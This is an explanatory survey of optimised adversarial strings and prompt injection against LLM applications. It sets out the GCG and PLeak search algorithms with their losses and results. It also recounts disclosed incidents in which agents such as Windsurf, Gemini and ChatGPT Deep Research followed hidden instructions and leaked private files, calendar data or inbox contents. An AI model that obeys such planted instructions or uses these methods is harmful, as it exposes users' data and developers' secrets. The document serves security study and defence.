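# Optimised adversarial strings that leak system prompts or trigger tool calls in deployed LLM applications

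## Hidden instructions, tool calls and optimised strings

A large language model (LLM) continues text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An LLM application combines an LLM with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the developer that comes before the user's message and is normally hidden from the user. Many applications also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or an email account.

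An optimised string is text that a search algorithm has assembled to make a model produce a chosen output. It often looks like gibberish. Attackers can use such strings for prompt extraction, which means getting an application to reveal its system prompt. They can also use them to force a tool call, which is output in a fixed syntax that the surrounding software executes. A forced tool call can fetch a web address or send an email in somebody else's name. Neither attack needs a conventional software bug, because both follow the same path as harmless requests.

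### From a request to a tool call

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, give an example of a harmless request that went wrong. They simulated an email client on Phi-3-medium, an open model. Its instructions allowed it to summarise emails, and to send them through a function call when the user asked, but told it never to act on requests inside emails. The task was to summarise emails, one of which, signed Daniel, asked its recipient to reply with the subject "Confirm".

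The application starts by joining text together. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, write the basic arrangement as

$$r = f_\theta(p_t \oplus q)$$

where $p_t$ is the system prompt, $q$ the user's query, $\oplus$ plain concatenation, $f_\theta$ the model and $r$ the response. Emails, web pages and other retrieved material go into the same sequence. Chat software does keep messages apart at first, in a list that gives each one a role (system, user, assistant). But the software then converts the list into a single run of tokens, with control tokens to mark the roles, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains for a widely used model library. Tool descriptions travel the same way. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds one system prompt out of the tool definitions, the tool settings and whatever system prompt the developer supplied.

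The model then continues the sequence. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a model asked about the temperature in Paris outputs a function name and two arguments, the place and the unit, in a structured notation. This output is still only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own."

Ordinary software executes the tool calls that a model writes. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a runtime that continuously scans the model's output. When it detects tool syntax, it pauses the model, executes the tool with the arguments it finds, inserts the result into the sequence and lets the model continue. The arguments may get little checking. In the automatic mode of vLLM, a program for serving models, their validity depends entirely on the model's output and the parser that extracts the call, according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*.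 Image rendering can also work as a tool. If a chat window renders images from markdown, a simple formatting notation, then a line of output containing an image address makes the user's browser request that address, which sends out any data encoded in it. The user does not see the syntax because the runtime hides it.

In the email client, Phi-3's output included a call to send Daniel his "Confirm" message, even though there was no attack and Daniel was writing to a person.

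### Why the boundary is soft

Only a label in front of Daniel's email and a sentence in the instructions marked it as data, and both were themselves tokens. A standard model has no separate channel for material that it should read but not obey. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that such a model even uses the same embedding (the vector of numbers that represents a token inside the network) for a given word whether it appears in an instruction or in a document.

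Developers have largely solved SQL injection, a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Parameterised queries stop this because the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. A database engine treats commands and data differently by design, but an LLM only predicts the next token, so he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

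Training on labelled conversations teaches models to respond to role markers, so there is some boundary between roles. But in the training data, the markers always match the style of the text, so text under a user marker also sounds like a user. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports an attempt to separate their effects, using probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. When style and marker conflicted, the assigned role followed the style. Text that merely sounds like a privileged role can therefore gain some of that role's authority.

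Zverev and colleagues put a number on the softness. They take a task, add an unrelated question as a probe, and run the model twice, once with the probe among the instructions and once with it inside the data. One task asks for the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" in the output is then a near-certain sign that the model answered the question instead of analysing it. Over 9,160 such examples, the score is

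$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\text{cases where the telltale word appears with the probe as instruction but not as data}}{\text{cases where it appears with the probe as instruction}}$$

A model that ignored every question in its data would score 1. Zverev and colleagues found that none of the models they tested scored high, and that careful prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* proposes changing the architecture by rotating the embeddings of data tokens to distinguish them from instructions, and reports better scores. But the tests use harmless questions, such as ones about crows, so a model could score well and still fail against a string optimised to attack it.

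### How the search works

The standard search algorithm is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for jailbreaking, which means making a chat model answer questions that its developers trained it to refuse. GCG starts from a target output. For a jailbreak, the target is the opening of a compliant answer, assuming that a model that has begun to comply will continue. For prompt extraction, the target is the system prompt of a practice application that the attacker has set up. For a forced tool call, the target is the call itself, in correct syntax.

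Next comes a measure of how far the current string is from success. Zou and colleagues use the negative log probability of the target. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, adversarial string included, and $x^\star$ is a target of $H$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. If the model assigns the target a probability of one in a million, the loss (in natural logarithms) is 13.8. If the probability is one half, the loss is 0.7. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the loss as the "surprise" of the target tokens, which the search tries to reduce. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language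 Models*, tracked the terms during jailbreak searches and found that most of the difficulty in reducing the loss comes from the first target token.

This is ordinary optimisation except that tokens are discrete, so a word cannot be moved five per cent of the way towards another. Trying every possible single-token change and keeping the best would be slow. With a string of 12 tokens, a length that Hui and colleagues used in several of their experiments, and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 12 × 32,000 = 384,000 swaps to try at each step. At a hundredth of a second per trial, one step would take over an hour. Searching all 12-token strings would mean trying about $10^{54}$ of them.

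Gradients make it manageable. The loss is a smooth function of the vectors that stand for the tokens, so one backward pass through the network gives, for each position in the string, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For a swap from a token with vector $e$ to one with vector $e'$, calculus supplies a cheap estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$$

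With the gradient, the algorithm can rank all 384,000 swaps using little more computation than that one pass. The ranking is rough, because the gradient estimates the effect of tiny changes and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist promising replacements at each position. It then samples randomly from the shortlist, runs each altered string through the model to get the true loss, keeps the string with the lowest loss, and repeats. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this separation between shortlisting and final selection. It replaces the real gradient with a predicted one and still makes the final choice by true loss.

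Small choices in this loop can make a large difference. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is nearly the same algorithm, except that it picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there, while GCG samples across all positions. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model, output exact target strings, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of them and GCG on 88%. Later work has kept a local step that is recognisably GCG's, but changed the targets, the starting string and where the string goes. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) changes how to choose which of several short searches to continue.

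### What the attacker has to see

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights. Someone who attacks a commercial application normally has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. Attackers usually get round this by transfer, optimising the string on an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

To make transfer more likely, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over many prompts and several open models and searched for a single string that worked on all of them. The resulting jailbreaks succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% of the time against Claude. They suggest that the gap may be related to Vicuna, one of their stand-in models, having been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. These results are for jailbreaking 2023 models and don't directly measure prompt leaks or tool calls, but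 they suggest that transfer depends on the pairing of stand-in and target. Liu and colleagues also describe direct transfer as limited. However, Fu and colleagues observe that many real products start from open-weight models, in which case the attacker's stand-in may be closely related to the target or nearly identical to it.

Hui and colleagues call their method "closed-box", a label that can mislead because it describes only the application they attack. They find the string with a white-box search on a model of their own.

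An attacker can also search without gradients by changing the string, sending it, scoring the reply and keeping the changes that helped. This requires only the model's replies, but a lot of them, and the provider can see every query. The search works better if the interface returns token probabilities, because the score then shifts slightly with each change, whereas many changes make no visible difference to plain text. Fu and colleagues note that black-box searches of this kind exist for jailbreaks and expect others to adapt them to tool misuse.

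Plain-language attacks need no optimisation. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Anyone can write that in a minute, whereas Hui and colleagues needed expertise and about two hours on a data-centre graphics card to produce their queries for a fairly small model. Optimisation can raise the success rate in some settings, and it can also conceal an attack's purpose. A person who finds the sentence in the CV knows what it is for, but Fu and colleagues designed their search so that a person reading the finished string can't tell what it does.

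### Who attacks whom

In prompt extraction, the attacker is a user of the application and the victim is its developer. The attacker can type anything, as often as the service allows, and reads every reply. Many developers want their prompts kept secret. On Poe, a platform that hosts LLM applications, Hui and colleagues counted 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%) whose developers had chosen to keep the system prompt confidential. The attacker has no copy of the real prompt to compare with the model's reply, and the model can invent a plausible one, so the attacker needs another way to tell whether an extracted prompt is real.

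In a forced tool call, the attacker is usually a third party and the victim is the user, though a user may also force a call to reach data that the developer meant to withhold. A third-party attacker never sees the victim's conversation but has to get the string into it. Fu and colleagues imagine a job-seeker who wants help with a cover letter and pastes in a prompt containing the string from a marketplace for shared prompts. The attacker can also put the string in a web page or an unsolicited email that the user later asks the LLM to summarise. This second method is indirect prompt injection, which the US standards institute NIST lists separately from direct injection in a taxonomy of attacks catalogued by the OECD.

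How the string reaches the model affects which defences could stop the attack. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore a string in an email, but not a pasted prompt, because the prompt arrives in the user's own message, where the model is supposed to follow instructions. An attacker who relies on a pasted prompt also gets no feedback from the victim, but can test the prompt beforehand on their own account.

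### Counting successes

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success and on the total the successes are divided by, and both vary a good deal. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows an early convention for jailbreaks, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a reply of pure nonsense also counts.

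The strictest common measure of a prompt leak is exact match, which requires the recovered text to equal the system prompt, ignoring punctuation. Substring match is looser because it accepts extra text around a complete copy. Hui and colleagues also report edit distance and semantic similarity, which give credit for partial leaks. A good paraphrase fails exact and substring match but scores well on semantic similarity, and it may be enough for someone who wants to know what the instructions are.

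A study of triggered tool calls can measure success at any of four stages: the model outputs valid syntax, the runtime executes it, the arguments contain the data the attacker wanted, and the data reaches its destination. Phi-3's call to Daniel was wrongly triggered but harmed nobody, since the client was simulated. Fu and colleagues report that on LeChat, the chat product of the French company Mistral, their string triggered the intended call every time, while the precision of the personal information it extracted was about 80%.

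Then there is the denominator. A rate per attempt and a rate per target can differ enormously, because attackers may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A defence that stops each attempt with 98% probability would then usually fail at least once against an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

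That sum depends almost entirely on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the 2% were instead an average over applications, one in fifty of which always leaks while the rest never do, a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen application would still have only a 2% chance of success. Real targets fall between these two cases, and the Poe trial by Hui and colleagues gives a rough idea of where. They attacked 50 applications whose system prompts were public, so that they could check the results. One optimised query recovered an exact match from 42% of them, and four queries together from 68%. Four independent tries at 42% would have given 89%. The shortfall was larger for substring matches, which rose from 60% with one query to 72% with four, compared with the 97% expected if the tries were independent. The comparison is loose because the four queries were different strings and the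 method keeps the text their replies share. Removing the surplus text probably also explains why exact matches rose faster. Still, an application that withstood one query was clearly more likely than average to withstand the next.

When a third party emails one string to a hundred people, $n$ is the number of recipients instead of retries. With a 2% chance of success per recipient, the attacker can expect two successes and, if the cases are independent, has the same 87% chance of at least one. Each recipient's own risk is still 2%.

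## What an attacker gains from a leaked prompt or a forced tool call

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the system prompt contains and what the application's tools can access. The most detailed evidence comes from security researchers who found flaws in an email assistant, a coding tool, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, and reported them to the developers. All of these attacks used plain language, so they show what an attacker can gain but not how often an optimised string would succeed.

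### What the prompts contain

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, all gathered in June and July 2026 from four public collections that volunteers maintain. Of these, 376 are leaks or reconstructions, and Anthropic published the other 31 itself. Some prompts appear in more than one collection, and about 370 remain without the near-duplicates. They could not verify the leaked prompts, which may be incomplete or altered.

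Most of the text is operating instructions. A simple classifier assigned 58% of the words to tools and protocols, 12% to formatting and style, and 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier got only 35 of 48 passages right in a check that was itself automated. A separate count of emphatic lines, containing words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", also found more about tool use (639) than about harmful content (56).

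For five Claude models, the collections hold both Anthropic's published prompt and a leaked one. The published versions average 3,080 words and the leaked versions 20,215. Measured in five-word sequences, the leaked file contains between 76% and 94% of the published text word for word in four of the pairs, and 38% in the fifth. This overlap suggests many leaks are largely genuine, although someone reconstructing a prompt could have started from the published one. Most of the extra 17,000 words are about tools, so someone who extracts one of these prompts mainly learns how the product operates and what it is connected to.

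### From a leaked prompt to a loss

A leaked prompt can be enough to copy a simple product. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people build by writing instructions, sometimes adding files or connections to outside services, and for many of them the instructions are most of the product. Wei, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, extracted the instructions of thousands of custom GPTs and found 119 pairs that were nearly identical. In two of those pairs, different builders used exactly the same text. Wei and colleagues read this as a sign of possible copyright infringement, but it doesn't show that anyone obtained the text through a leak, since both builders could have started from a public template.

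Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, judged that every leaked prompt in their survey revealed enough of the application's logic to reconstruct or clone it. This judgement is more convincing for an application that is just a prompt and a model than for one that also relies on private documents, its own code or a paid data source.

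A prompt can also contain something valuable in itself. Yang and colleagues found that the developer of a popular travel-planning application had written a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, into the system prompt so that the model could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service on the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers contacted them. Such cases seem uncommon, since only 1.6% of the leaked prompts in that survey contained access secrets. Patsakis and colleagues found none in their collection of 407 files. An automatic scanner flagged four, but these only discussed access tokens and where to store them. The companies whose prompts volunteers choose to collect may be more careful than the average developer.

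The best-known vulnerability report about a leaked prompt concerns EmailGPT, a service and browser extension that drafts emails inside Gmail using OpenAI's models. *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* (Alshehri, 2024) reports that anyone with access to the service could override the developer's instructions, make it reveal its system prompt, or have it carry out unrelated requests. The developer pays OpenAI for each request, so an attacker could also run up the bill. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-5184 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Alshehri tried to reach the developers three times and got no reply. His employer, the security company Black Duck, advised people to remove the application from their networks.

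The advisory doesn't claim that an attacker could read another person's emails. Yang and colleagues, citing the same CVE, go further than Alshehri and write that the attack could bypass execution controls and lead to unintended data disclosure.

Alshehri scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on CVSS, the standard severity scale, while INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 9.1 (critical). The breakdown of Alshehri's score counts only a loss of confidentiality and leaves out the denial of service and the bills that his advisory warns about. An assessment in the official CVE record, MITRE's *Prompt Injection in EmailGPT* (2024), lists no exploitation as of June 2024.

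A leaked prompt can also help an attacker plan a more serious attack. On the security blog Embrace The Red, examinations of new products start with the system prompt, to find tools that an injected instruction might trigger. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post there about a coding tool that can read and edit a programmer's files, describes finding a function for fetching web pages this way and basing the attack on it. The same information should be even more useful to someone using optimised strings. Leaked tool definitions supply the syntax for the target call, and the attacker can paste them into a practice application and optimise against that.

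Refusal rules are similarly useful to an attacker. Yang and colleagues found a few leaked prompts that included the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, and an attacker can learn from these which kinds of request to avoid.

### From a forced tool call to a loss

An attacker who forces a valid tool call with private data in its arguments can steal that data only if the tool can send it to an outsider, as *A Brief Exploration of Data Exfiltration using GCG Suffixes* (2024) points out. Training can make a model less likely to obey an injected instruction, but the developer decides which tools the model can use and what they can reach.

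The blog Embrace The Red demonstrated an attack on Windsurf using the web-reading function it had noticed in the system prompt. The address this function requests can carry data out. Embrace The Red put instructions in a source code file and asked Windsurf to analyse the file. Windsurf then read the project's `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and sent the contents to an outside server. The function didn't require approval, so the user saw no request for it. A second demonstration sent data out through automatic image loading.

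The blog Embrace The Red reported both problems to Windsurf on 30 May 2025. Windsurf confirmed receipt but did not answer further questions. Three months later, the blog published its findings without the attack text.

Windsurf was more responsive to the security company Tenable, which reported the same function that July. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a test in which the hostile text began in a file's name. The user only asked for help getting started with the project, and Windsurf sent information from the machine to an outside website. In September Windsurf wrote that it was still considering a solution and that users already had some protection, since the editor asks whether they trust a folder and disables the AI features if they say no. Tenable objects in its advisory that disabling those features stops the assistant from working as an assistant.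 It replied to Windsurf the same day, suggesting that the function require the user's approval. Its timeline records no further reply, and Windsurf had not fixed the flaw when Tenable published in October. Tenable rated the flaw medium, at 4.6, while Embrace The Red had described its own findings as high-severity.

A later Windsurf flaw shows how the damage grows with the application's powers. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33069 · Codeium · Windsurf* (2026), hostile web content could make Windsurf change its own configuration and register a malicious tool server. The attacker could then run commands on the user's computer, not just read its files. This flaw scored 8.0.

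The Gemini calendar flaw could expose private data to an attacker without a web request. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that the company Miggo Security had hidden instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the recipient later asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation too. It then summarised the user's private meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. The tool wrote only to the user's own calendar, but in many company calendars the attacker could see the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

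A tool call can also leak a system prompt. The Hacker News reports that the security company Praetorian got assistants to write their system prompts into form fields. Blocking the prompt from appearing in the chat window would not have stopped this leak.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information and writes reports. The agent had access to the user's Gmail account and could browse the web. A single email, with instructions hidden by its formatting, made the agent send data from the inbox to the attacker. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or company network had nothing to detect. Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). A researcher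 later got round the fix.

OpenAI's fix let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as given, so it could not add data to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains how Zvika Babo of Radware got around this with an attack he named ZombieAgent. His email supplied a set of addresses, and the private data determined which of them ChatGPT opened. A choice among $n$ addresses can convey up to $\log_2 n$ bits, so a rule against editing addresses slows the leak but does not stop it. Babo reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December.

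ZombieAgent could reach more than an inbox, because ChatGPT users can also connect Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Babo demonstrated one way to make the attack persist, so that ChatGPT would keep leaking later conversations, and another to spread it to more targets.

In all of these cases the attacker used access that the application already had. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists more examples from coding agents in August 2025. Devin had a tool for exposing a network port to the internet, and an injected instruction could make it open a port for the attacker. An agent without that tool could not have opened the port, even if an attacker fully controlled its output.

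Embrace The Red describes the Windsurf flaws as an example of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft but not every harm, because deleting a record or placing an order requires no private data and no reply to the attacker. The Gemini attack changed the user's records by creating an event. None of these attacks forced a purchase, and the only direct financial loss the reports describe is the possible bill for EmailGPT's developer.

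### Optimised strings in vulnerability records

There appears to be no CVE for an attack that used an optimised string. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 CVEs, the latest from August 2026, for products that let outside text pass for a developer's instructions. The list is incomplete, since INCIBE files the EmailGPT flaw under a more general class of injection flaws. The records also describe the weakness in the product and may leave out how the attacker came up with the text. According to GCVE's record for GitLab, a platform for managing code, an attacker could obtain the contents of a private issue "using prompt injection", which could in principle mean a handwritten or an optimised string.

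Promptfoo's catalogue entry *GCG Suffix Data Exfiltration* summarises research on three models, not a flaw in a named product. It describes adding an adversarial suffix to an injected instruction so that a model is more likely to send data out. Promptfoo notes that the entry's identifier is internal and not a CVE.

The closest case is an attack on Apple Intelligence, the AI system built into Apple's devices. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes combining an optimised string with a way to bypass Apple's filters, which made the on-device model produce text the researchers chose. They reported the attack in October 2025 and say that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) lists no CVE for the finding, so a vendor can evidently fix such a problem without one. RSAC's example made the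 model insult the user. RSAC argues that the same method might expose health data or family videos in apps that use the model, but the example did not show this.

Fu and colleagues used an optimised string to extract personal information from LeChat, which is stronger evidence that such strings can cause real losses. One likely reason vulnerability reports contain so few of these strings is that a reporter only has to show that an attack works. If an ordinary sentence does that, there is little point in running hours of computation to find a less readable one.

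### Whether a system prompt is a secret

Many developers try to protect their prompts. Patsakis and colleagues found at least one defence against extraction or injection in prompts from 35 of the 62 vendors, and in most cases it was only an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Their collection can't show how well such instructions work, because it contains only leaked prompts. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers about leaks, and many of those who replied were surprised that users could obtain the prompt.

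One view is that a system prompt is intellectual property and a leak is a vulnerability. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 top ten for LLM applications. When Yang and colleagues reported their findings to six platforms, Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave bounty acknowledgments. The other four acknowledged the reports but assigned no severity.

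One of the four was OpenAI, which says in its policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Yet OpenAI received the ZombieAgent report through its bounty platform and fixed the flaw within about three months. In that case, it could change what ChatGPT was able to do with a web address. There is no similarly obvious fix for a model's general tendency to repeat its instructions.

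In *Prompts Should Not Be Seen as Secrets* (2023), Zhang and Ippolito argued that developers should never rely on a prompt staying secret, after finding that simple attacks could extract prompts reliably. OWASP lists prompt leakage as a risk, but it also tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Anthropic goes further and publishes prompts for its Claude models. If the leaked versions are accurate, the published ones leave out most of the material about tools, so they only show that a company can publish part of a prompt without apparent harm. Anthropic may have left out the rest for security, or because few readers would want a 17,000-word prompt.

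The vulnerability reports mostly support Zhang and Ippolito's view. The travel application's developer made the mistake of putting the key in the prompt, which the leak then exposed. If the developer had kept the key in server-side code, an attacker who read the whole prompt would have learned only how the application plans routes. Keeping EmailGPT's prompt secret would not have stopped strangers from using the service for their own requests at the developer's expense. A limit on requests per user would at least have capped the bill.

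Keeping the system prompt secret would have done little to protect Windsurf, even though Windsurf is the best case for secrecy as a defence, since Embrace The Red learned from the prompt which tool to attack. Tenable's attack worked with a plain English label for the tool instead of its internal name, so an attacker probably didn't need the exact wording of the prompt. Requiring approval before contacting an unknown website would have blocked both demonstrations, even if the prompt were public. The published accounts of the Gemini and ChatGPT attacks don't describe any use of a leaked system prompt.

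Copying is different because the developer loses the text itself. Once a competitor has the prompt, permission settings don't help, and the developer can't revoke it like a key. Alibaba's and Baidu's medium rating seems reasonable for a developer whose whole product is a page of careful instructions, although the two identical pairs that Wei and colleagues found are weak evidence of how often such copying happens. The developer can still try to keep the prompt private, but it would be safer to put anything hard to replace, such as private data or specialised code, where the model can use it but can't recite it.

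## Laboratory experiments on extracting system prompts

In a laboratory test, the experimenter chooses the system prompt, so they can easily check whether an attack has recovered it. Hui and colleagues published PLeak in 2024 and describe it as the first method to automate prompt extraction. Earlier attackers wrote their queries by hand.

### How PLeak finds a query

The attacker first collects system prompts to stand in for the victim's and pairs each with an open model to make practice applications. A search much like GCG then looks for one query that makes all of them repeat their prompts. A query that works on many different prompts is probably triggering repetition in general, so it may also work on a prompt the attacker has never seen.

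If $D$ is the set of stand-in prompts and $n_p$ the number of tokens in prompt $p$, the loss for a query $q$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_{p \in D} \frac{1}{n_p} \log \Pr(p \mid p \oplus q)$$

where $\Pr(p \mid p \oplus q)$ is the probability that the model, given the prompt followed by the query, outputs the prompt again. Without the division by $n_p$, a 200-token prompt would count roughly ten times as much as a 20-token one, and the search would mostly serve the long prompts. With it, each prompt contributes its average loss per token.

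The average loss per token has to be very low, because extraction requires the whole text. An average loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99% for each token. If the application samples tokens with these probabilities, it reproduces a 100-token prompt without a mistake only 37% of the time. With an average loss of 0.001, the figure is 90%.

A search that targets complete prompts from the start easily gets stuck on a mediocre query. PLeak therefore begins by targeting only the first few tokens of each stand-in prompt. It finds a good query for those, uses it as the starting point for a longer target, and repeats this until the target covers each whole prompt. The loss has the same form at each stage, with $p$ cut to its first $t$ tokens and $t$ in place of $n_p$.

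The early tokens matter most because they steer the rest of the reply. Once a reply contains the first sentence of the system prompt, the most likely continuation is the second, which the model can copy from earlier in its context. If the reply opens with an apology, the model is unlikely to go on to reveal the prompt. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that the first target token caused most of the difficulty in jailbreaks.

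PLeak's individual steps differ only slightly from GCG's. It tests all the shortlisted swaps instead of a random sample, makes the best one and stops when no swap helps.

The attacker then sends several finished queries to the real application. Each reply may surround the prompt with different extra text, such as a greeting or a comment. PLeak compares the replies in pairs, looks for matching sentences, and keeps the longest matching text as its reconstruction. Matching replies don't prove that the text is real, since a model could make the same mistake twice. Hui and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run the reconstructed prompt in their own application and see whether it behaves like the original.

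### Results on five open models

For the offline tests, Hui and colleagues used five sets of prompts and five open models, giving 25 combinations. One set contained role descriptions written for ChatGPT. The other four came from datasets on financial sentiment, film reviews, reading comprehension and social situations. The models were GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, all small and released between 2021 and 2023.

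PLeak's exact-match rate averaged 82.3%. It ranged from 32.7% for LLaMA-2 with the social-situation prompts to 100% for GPT-J with the film-review prompts and the role descriptions.

Hui and colleagues compared PLeak with handwritten queries from Perez and Ribeiro and from Zhang and Ippolito. They also adapted two jailbreaking methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to extract prompts. AutoDAN evolves readable text instead of gibberish. If a comparison attack had several queries, a match from any of them counted as a success. The table gives averages over the 25 combinations, except in the last column, which gives averages over the five prompt sets on Vicuna.

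| Attack | Exact match | Substring match | Exact match, Vicuna only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro (handwritten) | 9% | 14% | 27% |
| Zhang and Ippolito (handwritten) | 8% | 23% | 25% |
| Adapted GCG | 19% | 24% | 17% |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 11% | 18% | 6% |
| PLeak | 82% | 90% | 72% |

PLeak's lead is large on every measure, but exact match understates how well the handwritten queries worked. On the role descriptions, replies to Zhang and Ippolito's queries contained the complete prompt 43% of the time but matched it exactly only 8% of the time, because the other replies included extra text that a person could often spot and delete.

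The choice of models also put the handwritten queries at a disadvantage. GPT-J and OPT were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect plain English requests to work on them. Vicuna was trained on users' conversations, which makes it the closest of the five to a modern assistant. On Vicuna, both handwritten collections beat both adapted jailbreaks, although PLeak remained well ahead.

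Adapted GCG performed poorly overall but recovered 98% of the role descriptions from OPT and 94% from GPT-J. Hui and colleagues attribute these high recovery rates to the similar pattern that all the role descriptions follow. An ordinary search may be enough when the attacker can predict how the prompt begins.

It is less clear how much lengthening the target gradually helps PLeak. The social-situation prompts are, on average, shorter than PLeak's first stage, so lengthening can hardly have helped there. PLeak still recovered 66% of them, against 21% for adapted GCG, perhaps because it checks the possible swaps more thoroughly. The reading-comprehension prompts are the longest, so they are a better test. With those prompts on LLaMA-2, both match rates fell as the stages became larger, which suggests that small stages help.

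These tests favoured the attacker because the stand-in model had the same architecture as the target and the prompts contained no added instruction to keep them secret. The results also depended on how the application selected tokens. In a separate test on LLaMA-2, exact match was 97% when the application used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply as a whole, but 56% when it sampled tokens at random.

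The prompts were also short, averaging 23 to 190 tokens depending on the set, whereas the leaked Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined average more than 20,000 words. With a loss of 0.001 per token, random sampling would reproduce even 20,000 tokens flawlessly only about once in 500 million attempts. An attacker would presumably accept a copy with a few mistakes, so exact match becomes a less useful measure as prompts get longer.

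### When the stand-ins differ from the target

Hui and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about the model or the prompt. A wrong guess about the model reduced the attack's success only to a limited extent. A query optimised on LLaMA-2 recovered exact copies of 90% of the role descriptions from GPT-J, 93% from Falcon and all of them from OPT. Across all pairings of these four models, substring match ranged from 63% to 100%. The test did not include Vicuna, which had the lowest average exact-match rate in the main comparison.

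A poor choice of stand-in prompts could reduce recovery more. Queries optimised on the financial prompts recovered 99% of the film-review prompts, but queries optimised on the social-situation prompts recovered only 23% of them. The financial and film-review prompts both include worked examples after the instruction, and the social-situation prompts don't. In the opposite direction, queries optimised on the film-review prompts recovered 99% of the social-situation prompts. The format of the stand-ins therefore seems to matter more than their subject, and queries optimised on the more complicated format also work on the simpler one.

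When both the model and the prompt set differed from the target, substring match ranged from 39% to 99%. Hui and colleagues' trial on Poe was harder still because they didn't know which model each application used.

Quadrupling the number of stand-ins raised the exact-match rate from 40% to 73% for role descriptions on LLaMA-2. Queries optimised on English prompts also worked on prompts in other languages, with exact-match rates of 57% for Chinese and 49% for German. The English rate for the same model and dataset was 76%, although Hui and colleagues describe the results in other languages as on par with English.

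### Concentrating on the hardest tokens

PLeak changes the order in which the search meets the target tokens. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, change how much each token counts. The usual loss is a plain average over the target. Theirs gives more weight to the tokens that the model currently finds least likely:

$$\mathcal{L}^e = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\alpha}}$$

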